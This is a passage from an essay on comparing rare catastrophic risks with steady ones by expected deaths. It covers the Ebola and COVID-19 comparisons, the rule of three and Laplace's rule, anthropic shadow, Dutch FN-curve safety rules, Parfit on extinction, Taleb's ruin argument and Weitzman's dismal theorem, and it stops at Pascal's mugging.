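Suppose nobody knows whether the invented threat can cause a catastrophe at all. Someone who starts by giving this a 50 per cent probability should lower it to about 38 per cent after 50 quiet years, and should then expect about 3,900 deaths a year. Someone who starts at 1 per cent should expect about 160. Both have reasoned correctly from the same record, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty because they started with different beliefs. A catastrophe with a yearly chance above 6 per cent would probably have happened by now, but the record does little to show which lower figure is right.

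In the interview with Walker, Taleb advises people to assume that extreme events are possible unless they understand the process well enough to rule them out, as biology rules out a person five kilometres tall. This is a good reason to distrust a record with no extreme events, but a possible event can still be so improbable that it adds little to expected deaths. Estimating its probability requires evidence from outside the short record, such as a longer history or an understanding of how the event could happen. Alexander based his estimate for giant asteroids on how often they strike over millions of years, far longer than humans have kept records. His estimate of 100 deaths a year is far below the toll from falls.

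## What happens to the comparison when the danger is growing or new?

Asteroids strike the Earth about as often now as they did a million years ago, so a very long record of past strikes is a good guide to future ones. But an infectious disease can become a thousand times deadlier within three months. When that happens, even a perfect count of its past deaths is a poor forecast of future deaths, whether or not the risk has a heavy tail.

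Suppose a new disease kills 100 people in one week, and weekly deaths then double every week. Twelve weeks later it kills 100 × 2¹² = 409,600 people a week. Someone who averaged the first four weeks (100, 200, 400 and 800 deaths) would have expected 375 a week, which is too low by a factor of about 1,100. Waiting for more data doesn't help, because the average over all thirteen weeks is about 63,000, less than a sixth of the latest figure. The average fails because the expected number of deaths keeps rising, even if none of these weeks is a rare extreme.

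Tobacco kills about 140,000 people a week worldwide. If a disease kills 100 people in one week and its weekly deaths keep doubling every week, it will kill 102,400 people a week ten weeks later, so a comparison of deaths will still rank it below tobacco. The following week it will kill 204,800, more than tobacco does.

Small errors in the growth rate also become large errors in the toll. If deaths double every eight days instead of every seven, the disease kills about 145,000 people a week after twelve weeks. If they double every six days, it kills about 1.6 million. If six and eight days are equally likely, the expected weekly toll is about 890,000, more than twice the figure for seven days. In their reply to Ioannidis, Taleb and colleagues make the general point that uncertainty about growth raises expected deaths on balance. It can even produce a fat tail. Suppose deaths multiply by eʳ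 over some period, and the chance that r exceeds y declines exponentially, as e^(−λy). The chance that deaths multiply by more than x is then e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ), a power law with α = λ.

No disease keeps doubling for long. If this one kept doubling every week, within 26 weeks it would have killed more people than there are in the world. Growth slows when the disease runs out of people to infect or when people change how they live, and the early death counts give little indication of when that will happen.

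### Ebola in 2014

In 2014 Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in an outbreak larger than all earlier ones combined. In October, after a man who had travelled from Liberia died of it in Dallas, several American commentators told readers to worry about other things. Salon's *6 things Americans should fear more than Ebola* (2014) put cancer and heart disease first and quoted Jeffrey Duchin, of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, as saying of causes of death in the United States that "Everything is higher than Ebola". Kopytoff's *5 things that will kill you before Ebola does* (2014) listed smoking, which killed more than 480,000 Americans a year, as well as car crashes and falls from ladders at work, which killed 33,783 and 113 people in 2011. Ebola had killed one person in the United States and nearly 5,000 worldwide.

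Taleb called this kind of reasoning "the empiricism of the idiots" in Business Insider's *Nassim Taleb* (2014). He argued that cancer rates are stable, while the number of people catching Ebola was doubling every 20 days. He wanted urgent action in West Africa, including travel restrictions that might look like an overreaction, because an epidemic is easiest to slow near its source.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had also expected rapid growth. In September it estimated that, without further intervention or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have a total of about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases (CDC, *Questions and Answers*, 2014).

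*Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* (Wendelboe, McCumber and colleagues, 2018) puts the epidemic's final toll at 28,646 reported cases and 11,323 deaths. If the nearly 5,000 deaths of late October had kept doubling every 20 days, they would have passed a year of American smoking deaths in a little over four months, but they doubled only once more. Doctors diagnosed four cases in the United States, and only the man in Dallas died.

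Taleb's doubling time of 20 days was reasonable for Liberia, where Wendelboe and colleagues give 15 to 20 days at the height of the epidemic. In Guinea and Sierra Leone it was 30 to 40 days. But Liberia's cases had peaked around 21 September, almost four weeks before his comments appeared, so they were no longer doubling.

*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) explains why most forecasts were too high. National totals seemed to grow exponentially, but they combined many local outbreaks that began at different times, and most of these slowed after a few rounds of infection. Ebola spreads through close contact, and more than 70 per cent of infections could come from relatives, so the virus often ran out of new people to reach. People also changed their behaviour. Growth in the Guinean district where the epidemic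 probably began was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale response.

The benefit of the alarm is harder to judge. Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates probably spurred the strong international response. Wendelboe and colleagues doubt that the largest American commitment did much to end the epidemic, because President Obama announced it only a week before Liberia's peak. They credit West Africans who taught their neighbours about the disease and changed how they greeted one another and buried the dead. Warnings may have contributed to those changes too, but we can't observe how the epidemic would have gone without them.

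The commentators were right that Ebola would kill very few Americans, but most of their figures were no evidence for it, because the number of ladder deaths has no bearing on how fast a virus spreads. Cole (2014) gave a much better reason in *Top 5 Things More Americans will die of than Ebola this Year*, arguing that Ebola is too hard to catch to cause a pandemic. Taleb was right to object to the comparison with cancer, but a doubling time measured over a few weeks was also weak evidence about the following year.

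After the epidemic, the radiologist Saurabh Jha defended Taleb in *Why Doctors (And Everybody Else) Should Read Books by Nassim Taleb*, published on The Health Care Blog. He conceded that the experts' prediction had come true, but argued that they had ignored how much worse it would have been to underestimate Ebola than to overestimate it. This is a good argument for some precaution, but it doesn't show how much is justified, because the same asymmetry exists for every new infection, including the many that would die out anyway.

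### The new coronavirus in early 2020

Five years later, journalists and officials made the same comparison with influenza as the common killer. In late January 2020, KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* told Americans that flu was a far greater threat than the new coronavirus. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, said of the coronavirus, "The risk is trivial." Mother Jones (2020) published a similar article a few days later. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, also published one, *The Flu Is Still a Bigger Health Threat in the U.S* (2020), and updated it on 27 February. On 9 March, President Donald Trump used the comparison to argue that life and the economy should carry on as usual. Gizmodo's *Stop Comparing the New Coronavirus to the Flu* called this dangerously short-sighted.

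| Date in 2020 | Coronavirus deaths | US flu deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 26 worldwide | 6,600 | KFF Health News |
| End of January | more than 100 in China | 8,200–20,000 | Mother Jones |
| 27 February | 2,794 worldwide | 16,000 | KQED |
| 9 March | 22 in the US | more than 37,000 | Trump, in Gizmodo |

The worldwide count rose about a hundredfold between the first and third rows, doubling roughly every five days. Flu deaths rose less than threefold.

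The articles gave sensible advice for the week they appeared, because an American was then much more likely to catch flu and could get a vaccine against it. But they were poor guides to the rest of the year, and they contained some of the evidence for that. KFF Health News reported that nobody had antibodies against the new virus and that each patient seemed to infect about two others. At that rate, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection.

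Flu had killed more Americans largely because it had infected so many. By the figures in the same article, it killed about 1 in 2,000 of the 13 million Americans it sickened that winter. KQED reported that 2.3 per cent of known coronavirus patients had died. *Are you more likely to die from the flu than coronavirus?* (Funke, 2020) pointed out on 10 March that a person infected with the coronavirus was more likely to die than a person infected with flu. PBS's *Why it's too early to compare COVID-19 with the flu*, written when there were about 84,000 known cases, treated the uncertainty about the virus as a reason to contain it urgently.

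Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) published the best-known early warning, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, on 26 January. They argued that early estimates of how fast the virus spread were probably too low, because a few people infect very many others and a small sample is likely to miss them. They expected early death rates to be too low as well, because people die some time after doctors identify their cases. Nobody yet knew whether people without symptoms could pass on the virus, and the paper warned that if they could, checking temperatures at ports might not work. It recommended restricting travel and contact immediately, while the virus was still poorly understood.

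Norman and colleagues went too far in claiming that practically all the uncertainty made matters worse. Early estimates of death rates can also be too high, because doctors miss mild cases. KFF Health News reported 26 deaths among about 800 known cases, a rate of roughly 3 per cent. It also reported a British estimate that 4,000 people had the virus, which would put the rate below 1 per cent. Nothing known about this virus supported Norman and colleagues' further claim that failing to reduce mobility would "eventually cost everything", in this outbreak or a later one. But they were right that the virus could spread around the world, and that early restrictions would be justified if they could stop it.

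The American death toll passed Trump's flu figure within about six weeks of his tweet, and COVID-19 killed about 350,000 Americans in 2020. Mother Jones changed its headline and added a note on 26 March saying that understanding of the virus had changed considerably. People made the comparison again in April, according to Scientific American's *Comparing COVID-19 Deaths to Flu Deaths Is like Comparing Apples to Oranges*, when an influential model lowered its forecast of American deaths by the summer to 60,400, about as many as in a bad flu season. The actual toll passed that number around the end of April.

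Taleb and colleagues report 640,000 deaths worldwide by 25 July, close to the top of WHO's range for a whole year of seasonal flu. They object to calling this "only" 640,000, because nearly every place with the virus had taken measures against it and nobody could observe what would have happened without them.

Ebola and COVID-19 had each killed few Americans when the articles appeared, so they looked alike in a comparison of deaths, but they spread differently. Chowell and colleagues note that diseases that spread easily through the air, such as flu, grow almost exponentially in a pandemic, while Ebola tends to stay within households, clinics and funerals. By late February, KQED was reporting that the coronavirus spread through coughs and sneezes, much like flu.

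### What an empty record proves

People who expected little harm from the coronavirus had a precedent. Two other new coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, but SARS killed 774 people and MERS had killed 858 by early 2020. A record with no catastrophes is some evidence of safety, and two simple rules help show how much.

The first is the rule of three. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, independent of other years. The chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this to 5 per cent, p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 80 years without the event, yearly probabilities up to 3.7 per cent remain compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence, because any higher probability would produce 80 years without the event less than 5 per cent of the time.

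If an event that would kill a million people isn't in the record, its recorded average is zero deaths a year. But a 3.7 per cent chance each year would mean 37,000 expected deaths a year, almost as many as die on American roads. The rule doesn't imply that the chance is likely to be that high, since the same record is compatible with an event that can never happen.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It assumes that, before any evidence, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these values is 1/(n + 1), and the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of another year without the event, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of the event is 1/(n + 2). After 80 empty years this is 1 in 82, or 1.2 per cent, about a third of the limit from the rule of three.

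Laplace's estimate depends heavily on its starting assumption when the record is short. A new technology that has gone one year without a disaster has a 1 in 3 chance of one next year if the calculation counts in years, and a 48 per cent chance if it counts in months. After 80 years the choice of unit hardly matters, but the rule still gives a 1.2 per cent chance next year to any event that has not happened in that time, however far-fetched. For a hundred unrelated, invented catastrophes, it gives a 71 per cent chance that at least one will happen next year. A sensible estimate therefore has to include what people know about how the event could happen.

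Laplace's rule, applied to the two earlier coronaviruses, gives a 1 in 4 chance that the next one would break the pattern. Two cases are too few for the 3/n approximation, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 78 per cent, so the precedent was very weak evidence that the risk was trivial.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call inferring safety from a few lucky outcomes the "Russian roulette fallacy". If a player spun a six-chamber revolver before each turn, they would have to survive 17 turns before we could rule out a 1 in 6 chance of death with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a 1 in 10,000 chance would take about 30,000 turns.

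Both rules also assume a stable rate. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe has been doubling every ten years, 80 years without one is still compatible with a chance of up to about 19 per cent in the latest year, because most of those years were much safer than the last few.

### When prevention keeps the toll low

A danger can also have a small death toll because people work hard to control it. On 20 July 2014, a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, the largest city in Nigeria. This was the first time anyone had recorded the virus reaching another country by air. Health workers monitored at least 891 people who might have caught it. Nigeria had 20 cases and 8 deaths, and was free of Ebola three months after the man arrived.

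Wendelboe and colleagues credit the response with preventing a large outbreak. We can't be sure how many people would have died without it, since some outbreaks end by themselves, but the man infected several others, and Liberia later had over 10,000 cases. It would be a mistake to use the eight deaths to argue that Nigeria didn't need to trace contacts, because the tracing helped keep the number that low.

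Measles is a similar but much older case. KFF Health News reports that one patient infects 12 to 18 unvaccinated people, and that in a single year measles killed 5,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, more than twice as many as Ebola did there. Measles kills few Americans because most of them are vaccinated. *Should we fear measles more than Ebola?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) reports that the largest American outbreak that year was in Ohio communities where few people were. The low national death toll is a fair measure of the danger to a vaccinated population, but not of how many people would die if vaccination stopped.

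### When old averages are too high

Better medicine and safer technology, by contrast, make past averages overstate the current danger. If deaths from some cause fall by 3 per cent a year, their average over the past 50 years is about 2.3 times the current figure. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people by KQED's figure, but doctors then had no flu vaccine and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed.

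Even within one epidemic, good care may greatly lower the death rate. Two of the ten Ebola patients whom Wendelboe and colleagues count as treated in the United States died, compared with about 40 per cent of patients overall. Ten people are too few for a reliable death rate, and several were health workers who may have been treated sooner than most. Still, an old death rate will probably be too high for a modern hospital.

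Opposing trends can affect the same danger at once. Norman and colleagues argue that historical estimates understate how quickly pandemics spread because travel is now faster and more frequent. But medicine has made many infections easier to survive, and researchers disagree about the net effect on pandemic deaths.

### Anthropic shadow

Human extinction is missing from every record people can examine, however likely it was, because nobody would be left to examine one that included it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this also distorts the record of disasters that might have killed everyone, such as giant volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. People are more likely to be alive to study the past if few such disasters happened, so counting past disasters tends to understate how often they occur.

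In a simple model, a disaster has probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among histories in which humanity survives, the share that contain the disaster is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, this share is only 9 per cent. Surviving histories understate the disaster's probability more when the disaster is deadlier.

The main reply to the anthropic shadow argument is that survival is itself evidence of safety. If 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 50 per cent chance of a disaster, and 1,000 safer ones each have a 10 per cent chance of an equally deadly disaster, people with no disaster in their past will live on 500 of the dangerous planets and 900 of the safer ones. Someone with no disaster on record should therefore put the chance of being on a dangerous planet at 500 in 1,400, or 36 per cent. A person who had never heard of anthropic shadow would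 reach the same answer by comparing the 50 and 90 per cent chances of no disaster.

The argument for a shadow assumes survival on both kinds of planet. Among survivors, 91 per cent on the dangerous planets and 99 per cent on the safer ones have an empty record, so the record would lower the chance of being on a dangerous planet only from 50 to 48 per cent. The disagreement is therefore about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example suggests that they may. A prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen has good reason to think that they meant to miss, although he could not have observed his own death. Others reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas nobody existed beforehand to see whether Earth's distant past would allow humans to evolve.

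That answer is weak for dangers that arose after people existed to think about them. Someone in 1945 who thought a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction and no chance at all were equally likely could have planned how to respond to each possible future. After 80 years of survival, that person should have lowered the probability of the 1 per cent yearly chance from 50 to 31 per cent.

Some evidence also avoids the problem, such as craters on the Moon, which record impacts that could not have killed anyone on Earth. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, since at any higher rate the chance of surviving so long would be less than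 one in a million. They examined several models of the selection effect and judged that it was unlikely to change this limit much, partly because extinction rates among other mammals are consistent with the limit. The limit does not cover dangers that people have created recently, such as nuclear weapons and AI, because humans lived without them for almost all of those 200,000 years.

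## Does it matter if the deaths come all at once?

So far, the difficulty has been estimating a rare threat's expected deaths. Suppose now that everyone knows them. A steady threat kills 10,000 people a year in separate accidents. A rare catastrophe (the invented threat without its 100 ordinary deaths) has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. Each causes 10,000 expected deaths a year.

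| | Steady killer | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly toll | 100 | about 99,500 |
| Chance of no deaths in a century | practically none | 37% |
| Chance of a million deaths in one year, at least once in a century | practically none | 63% |
| Chance of 2 million or more deaths in a century | practically none | 26% |

Annual deaths from the steady hazard have a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100. For the rare catastrophe, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million people, the standard deviation is 1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99,500, almost a thousand times as large. The chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent.

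In a country of 100 million people, each resident has the same 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying from either threat. Comparing deaths per year therefore ranks the two as equally important, which can be wrong even when the forecast of deaths is perfect.

### Hospitals, insurers and institutions

Deaths that share a cause can do more harm per death than separate deaths, because the shared cause may overwhelm whatever normally limits the damage. If each patient needs a bed for a week, a hospital with 20 intensive-care beds can treat about 1,000 patients who arrive evenly over a year, but only 20 of 1,000 who arrive together.

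Sameer Kadri and colleagues measured how crowding affected survival in *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals* (2021). In the most crowded 1 per cent of hospital-months, COVID-19 patients' odds of dying were about twice those of similar patients in uncrowded ones. The researchers attributed nearly a quarter of all the deaths to crowding, which would mean it raised the toll by about 30 per cent. The study was observational, so some of the difference may be because crowded hospitals had sicker patients than their records showed.

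Insurance also depends on losses not happening all at once. Suppose a million households each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing a house worth $100,000. The expected loss is $100 per household per year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will face more than 1,100 claims only about once in a thousand years, so a premium slightly above $100 and a modest reserve are enough. If the risk instead comes from a single flood that would destroy every house, the expected loss is still $100 per household, but after the flood the insurer owes $100 billion, or about a thousand years of premiums.

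In *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) identifies this concentration of losses as an important obstacle to insuring against large floods in the Netherlands. When households can't buy full insurance at a price equal to their expected loss, bearing the risk typically costs them more than that loss. Jongejan concludes that it would then be wrong to set flood protection using a cost-benefit analysis that counts only expected losses.

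The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government should care only about expected costs, because it can spread losses over all its taxpayers. They assumed that each taxpayer's share is small and that the loss is unrelated to national income. A disaster that killed a million people would probably violate both assumptions.

There is less evidence about disasters that destroy institutions. In April 2010 a plane crash killed 96 people, including Poland's president, the head of its central bank and its most senior military commanders. Deputies took over, and Poles elected a new president less than three months later. A disaster that also killed the deputies, and the people who could train their successors, might have been much harder to recover from.

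These effects should be included in the estimate of expected deaths. If crowded hospitals would add 30 per cent to the toll of the rare catastrophe, its expected deaths are 13,000 a year instead of 10,000. A comparison that uses 13,000 already accounts for the crowding, so giving those deaths extra weight because of it would count the same harm twice. That leaves the moral question of whether a death matters more because others die at the same time.

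### Fairness and aversion to catastrophe

People are averse to catastrophe if they prefer many small accidents to one large one with the same expected number of deaths. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this preference conflicts with the wish to share risk fairly.

A case with two people shows why. Under one policy, Anna will certainly die and Ben will certainly live. Under another, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. Expected deaths are one either way. The even split is fairer, but it has a 25 per cent chance of killing both. Let D(n) be how bad n deaths are, with D(0) = 0. Someone who judges policies only by the number of deaths and prefers the even split must believe that

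½D(1) + ¼D(2) < D(1)

which means that D(2) is less than twice D(1). Aversion to catastrophe requires it to be more than twice D(1), so nobody who judges by numbers alone can hold both attitudes.

Fairness and avoiding catastrophe don't always conflict. If a coin toss decides whether Anna or Ben dies, each has a 50 per cent chance and exactly one of them dies, so the policy is fair and cannot kill both. Keeney's result holds only if the risks are independent, and in real catastrophes they rarely are. It also doesn't allow fairness to be valued separately from the death toll. In the choice between the steady killer and the rare catastrophe, fairness gives no reason to prefer either, since every resident runs the same risk from each.

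In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) gave members of the public Keeney's choice between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of N and an independent 1 in N chance of death for each member. In a large group, the independent risks have about a 37 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 26 per cent chance of killing two or more. The answers suggested that most people were averse to catastrophe and preferred the certain single death.

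A popular attitude may still be a bad basis for policy, because it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can spend the same money to prevent either 10,000 expected deaths from rare catastrophes or 12,000 from causes that kill at a steady rate. If aversion to catastrophe leads it to choose the first option, it should expect 2,000 more people to die. Defenders of that choice have to explain what benefit justifies the extra deaths, given that effects such as crowded hospitals and failed insurers have already been counted.

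### Weighting deaths by the size of the accident

Some risk analysts have expressed the aversion to many deaths at once as a formula in which an accident that kills N people counts as Nᵇ deaths, with b greater than 1. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reviewed the empirical evidence in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) and found too little justification for any such formula.

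The comparison depends heavily on b. With b = 1.1, the rare catastrophe is about 4 times as bad as the steady killer. With b = 1.5 it is 1,000 times as bad, and with b = 2 it is a million times as bad. A government that applied b = 2 literally would have to treat one accident that kills 1,000 people as being as bad as a million accidents that kill one person each.

Slovic and colleagues also objected that the number of deaths is often a poor guide to an accident's effect on society, because people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, so any power of N gives it a weight of zero, yet it changed the nuclear industry for decades. A train crash that kills dozens may change very little, because people already understand how trains crash. Slovic and colleagues recommended modelling the likely consequences of each kind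 of accident. That is better advice than choosing an exponent, but it is much harder to follow for an event that has never happened.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook, describes a gentler adjustment that a Dutch advisory committee on water defences proposed. The committee added three times the standard deviation to the expected deaths. That gives 10,300 for the steady killer and about 308,500 for the rare catastrophe, so the catastrophe counts as 30 times as bad. Like the exponent b, the multiplier of three is a choice.

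### The Dutch frequency-number line

Dutch rules for chemical plants and other hazardous sites built in an aversion to catastrophe by using a frequency-number (FN) curve. For each number n, the curve gives the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least n people (the exceedance probability). Engineers list the accidents that could happen at a site and estimate each one's yearly probability and death toll. For each n, they add up the probabilities of the accidents that would kill at least n people. They then compare the resulting curve with a line that marks how much risk is tolerable.

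The Dutch line set the tolerable chance of an accident killing n or more people at 10⁻³/n² a year. This works out to 1 in 100,000 for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. Ten times the deaths required a hundredth of the probability, whereas TU Delft calls a line risk-neutral if it requires a tenth.

Suppose one plant has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and another has a 1 in 5 million chance each year of one that kills 100. The first plant is under the line and the second is over it, although the second plant's expected deaths are less than half as high (0.00002 a year against 0.00005).

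*Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for Dutch local officials from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, describes the line for such accidents as a reference value rather than a strict legal limit. Municipalities had some discretion to exceed it but had to justify doing so. The strict limit was on the risk to individuals. Nobody could build a house where a person who stayed outdoors all year would have more than a 1 in a million chance of dying in an accident at the site.

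The line's history gives little reason to square n in particular. According to Jongejan, the government developed the line for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) stations, then extended it to all hazardous sites, including refineries. A former senior official recalled that politicians thought they couldn't set a looser standard for other sites than for LPG stations. In its cost-benefit analyses for flood defences, the same country gave every death equal weight, although a flood can kill far more people than an accident at an LPG station.

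Using an FN line can also lead to strange results. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes for hazardous cargo under a rule that tests each kilometre separately. Every kilometre of the first route is exactly at the limit, while one kilometre of the second is five times over it and the rest are far below. The first route passes and the second fails, even though the second is safer as a whole. Similarly, splitting a large plant into smaller companies can change whether it passes without making anyone safer.

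The Netherlands moved away from the curve when a new planning law took effect on 1 January 2024. Officials had found that the curve didn't match how administrators and citizens think about risk. The law introduced "attention areas", the zones around a site where an accident could harm people even indoors. In *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a letter to parliament, the infrastructure ministry refused to shrink these zones to the places where the yearly chance of death exceeds 1 in 100 million. At about a third of companies, the smaller zone would have ended inside or barely outside the company's grounds, so municipalities could have ignored accidents that would reach well beyond it. The ministry wanted planners to see how far harm could extend even when the chance was small, partly because a different layout can sometimes make a whole area safer at little cost.

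This uses the worst case more modestly than the old line did. Planners look at the largest accidents before they build, but they don't have to agree on how many separate deaths a large accident should count as.

### Killing 99 per cent and killing everyone

Extinction raises a different problem, because the deaths may be a small part of the loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he expected most readers to disagree.

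Counting deaths supports the readers' view. With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99 per cent of them causes 7.92 billion deaths. Killing everyone would add 80 million, making the toll only 1 per cent larger.

Parfit's reason was that extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later. He noted that the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years. If a billion people were alive at any given time during that period and each lived for 100 years, 10¹⁶ people would live in total, more than a million times as many as are alive now.

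In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public a version of the question. Only about a quarter agreed with Parfit, but about three-quarters did when told that survivors would have an extremely good future. Many people who disagree with Parfit may therefore be thinking about the deaths and not what would follow them.

A philosophical objection is that people who never exist cannot be victims. On this view extinction is terrible because 8 billion people die, and perhaps because their projects go unfinished, but nobody suffers the loss of the 10¹⁶ future lives. Parfit replied to views of this kind that large policies change who meets whom, and so which people are born. If a policy could be wrong only by making particular people worse off, it would not be wrong to leave a ruined planet to people who would not otherwise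 have existed. This is a persuasive reason to care how well future people live, but it doesn't establish that adding more happy people makes the world better, and Parfit's ranking needs something close to that.

The ranking also depends on whether the 80 million survivors could rebuild, since otherwise the 99 per cent war would end the future too, and on whether that future would be worth having. Neither is certain, but with so many possible lives at stake, even a modest chance of both would make the war that kills everyone much worse than the one that kills 99 per cent.

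### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues, treats extinction as special because nobody can recover from it. The paper compares extinction to a gambler losing everything. Ordinary losses average out over many rounds, but a gambler with nothing left can't keep playing.

Taleb and colleagues stress that small risks of ruin accumulate. If the chance of ruin is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. A society that accepts each year's risk because it is small will almost certainly be ruined eventually. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, which is a stricter rule than the "one percent doctrine" in counterterrorism.

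The arithmetic is right if the risk stays constant. If the risk falls fast enough, ruin is not certain even over unlimited time. For example, a yearly risk that starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century leaves an 82 per cent chance of never being ruined. The accumulation argument is therefore a strong reason to reduce a risk over time, but a weaker reason to refuse any exposure. A society might sensibly accept some danger now to be much safer later.

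Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because its harm lasts forever. Any probability of an infinite loss, however small, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can offset. They therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for such risks and demand near-certainty of safety before anyone takes an action that might cause global harm. On this basis, they recommend severe limits on genetically modified crops. They are less worried about nuclear energy, whose harm they consider more limited and better understood.

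But if every chance of ruin is infinitely bad, a 1 in 10 chance is no worse than a 1 in a trillion chance. Forbidding a technology also carries some chance of ruin, since the technology might have stopped a pandemic or an asteroid. Every option then has an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't be used to rank them. Choosing the option with the lowest probability of ruin would restore a ranking, but it would mean giving up any number of lives for the slightest reduction in that probability.

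Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by limiting the principle to harm that can spread around the world, and by treating some risks as practically zero because life on Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. These limits make the principle usable, but they also require judging how probable a danger is, which the infinity was supposed to make unnecessary. Jongejan accepts that it can be reasonable to act before harm is proven, but advises politicians not to be guided by the precautionary principle, because many versions of it count the risks of acting and overlook the benefits.

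The case for preventing extinction often doesn't depend on treating it as an infinite loss. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths a year among people now alive, which is more than tobacco causes. Anyone who believes the 0.1 per cent figure has a strong reason to act, even without counting future people.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar infinite result using standard cost-benefit analysis. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) set out what he called the dismal theorem, which says that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, so society should be willing to give up almost anything today to protect the future.

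The theorem combines a fat tail with the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. Suppose an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. Let the chance of k halvings be proportional to 1/k³, a power law. Ten halvings are 1,000 times less likely than one, but they make a dollar about a million times as valuable as it is now. Twenty halvings are only 8 times less likely than ten, and they multiply the value by about another million. Each further halving adds more than the one before to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, so that expected value is infinite.

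Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid here because people have limited data about extreme climate change. Even if the outcomes followed a bell curve, nobody would know exactly how wide it was, and allowing for that uncertainty produces a fat tail.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second assumption implausible because it implies that society would pay an unlimited amount to avoid an infinitesimal chance of zero consumption, though nobody treats the risk of an asteroid impact that way. Nordhaus also pointed out that governments can change course as they learn more about the climate.

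His objection shows that the value isn't literally infinite, and Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything on the climate. Weitzman's better point was that removing the infinity doesn't produce a reliable answer. In the example, someone could stop counting after ten halvings, when consumption is about a thousandth of normal, or after twenty, when it is about a millionth. Stopping after twenty makes the expected value of the dollar more than 100,000 times as large as stopping after ten, and climate data can't determine which to choose. A sensible stopping point is the level of consumption at which people can no longer survive. The result then depends on how bad extinction is, a question that Parfit raised and that economics doesn't settle.

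The dismal theorem is a reason for caution about putting a value on the worst outcomes. It is not an objection to counting deaths itself, because expected deaths can't exceed the size of the population.

### Pascal's mugging

Even a finite loss causes problems for expected-value reasoning if it is large enough. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which builds on a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a much larger reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. The mugger keeps raising the promised reward until its expected value, even at the tiny probability Pascal gives it, exceeds the value of what is in the wallet.

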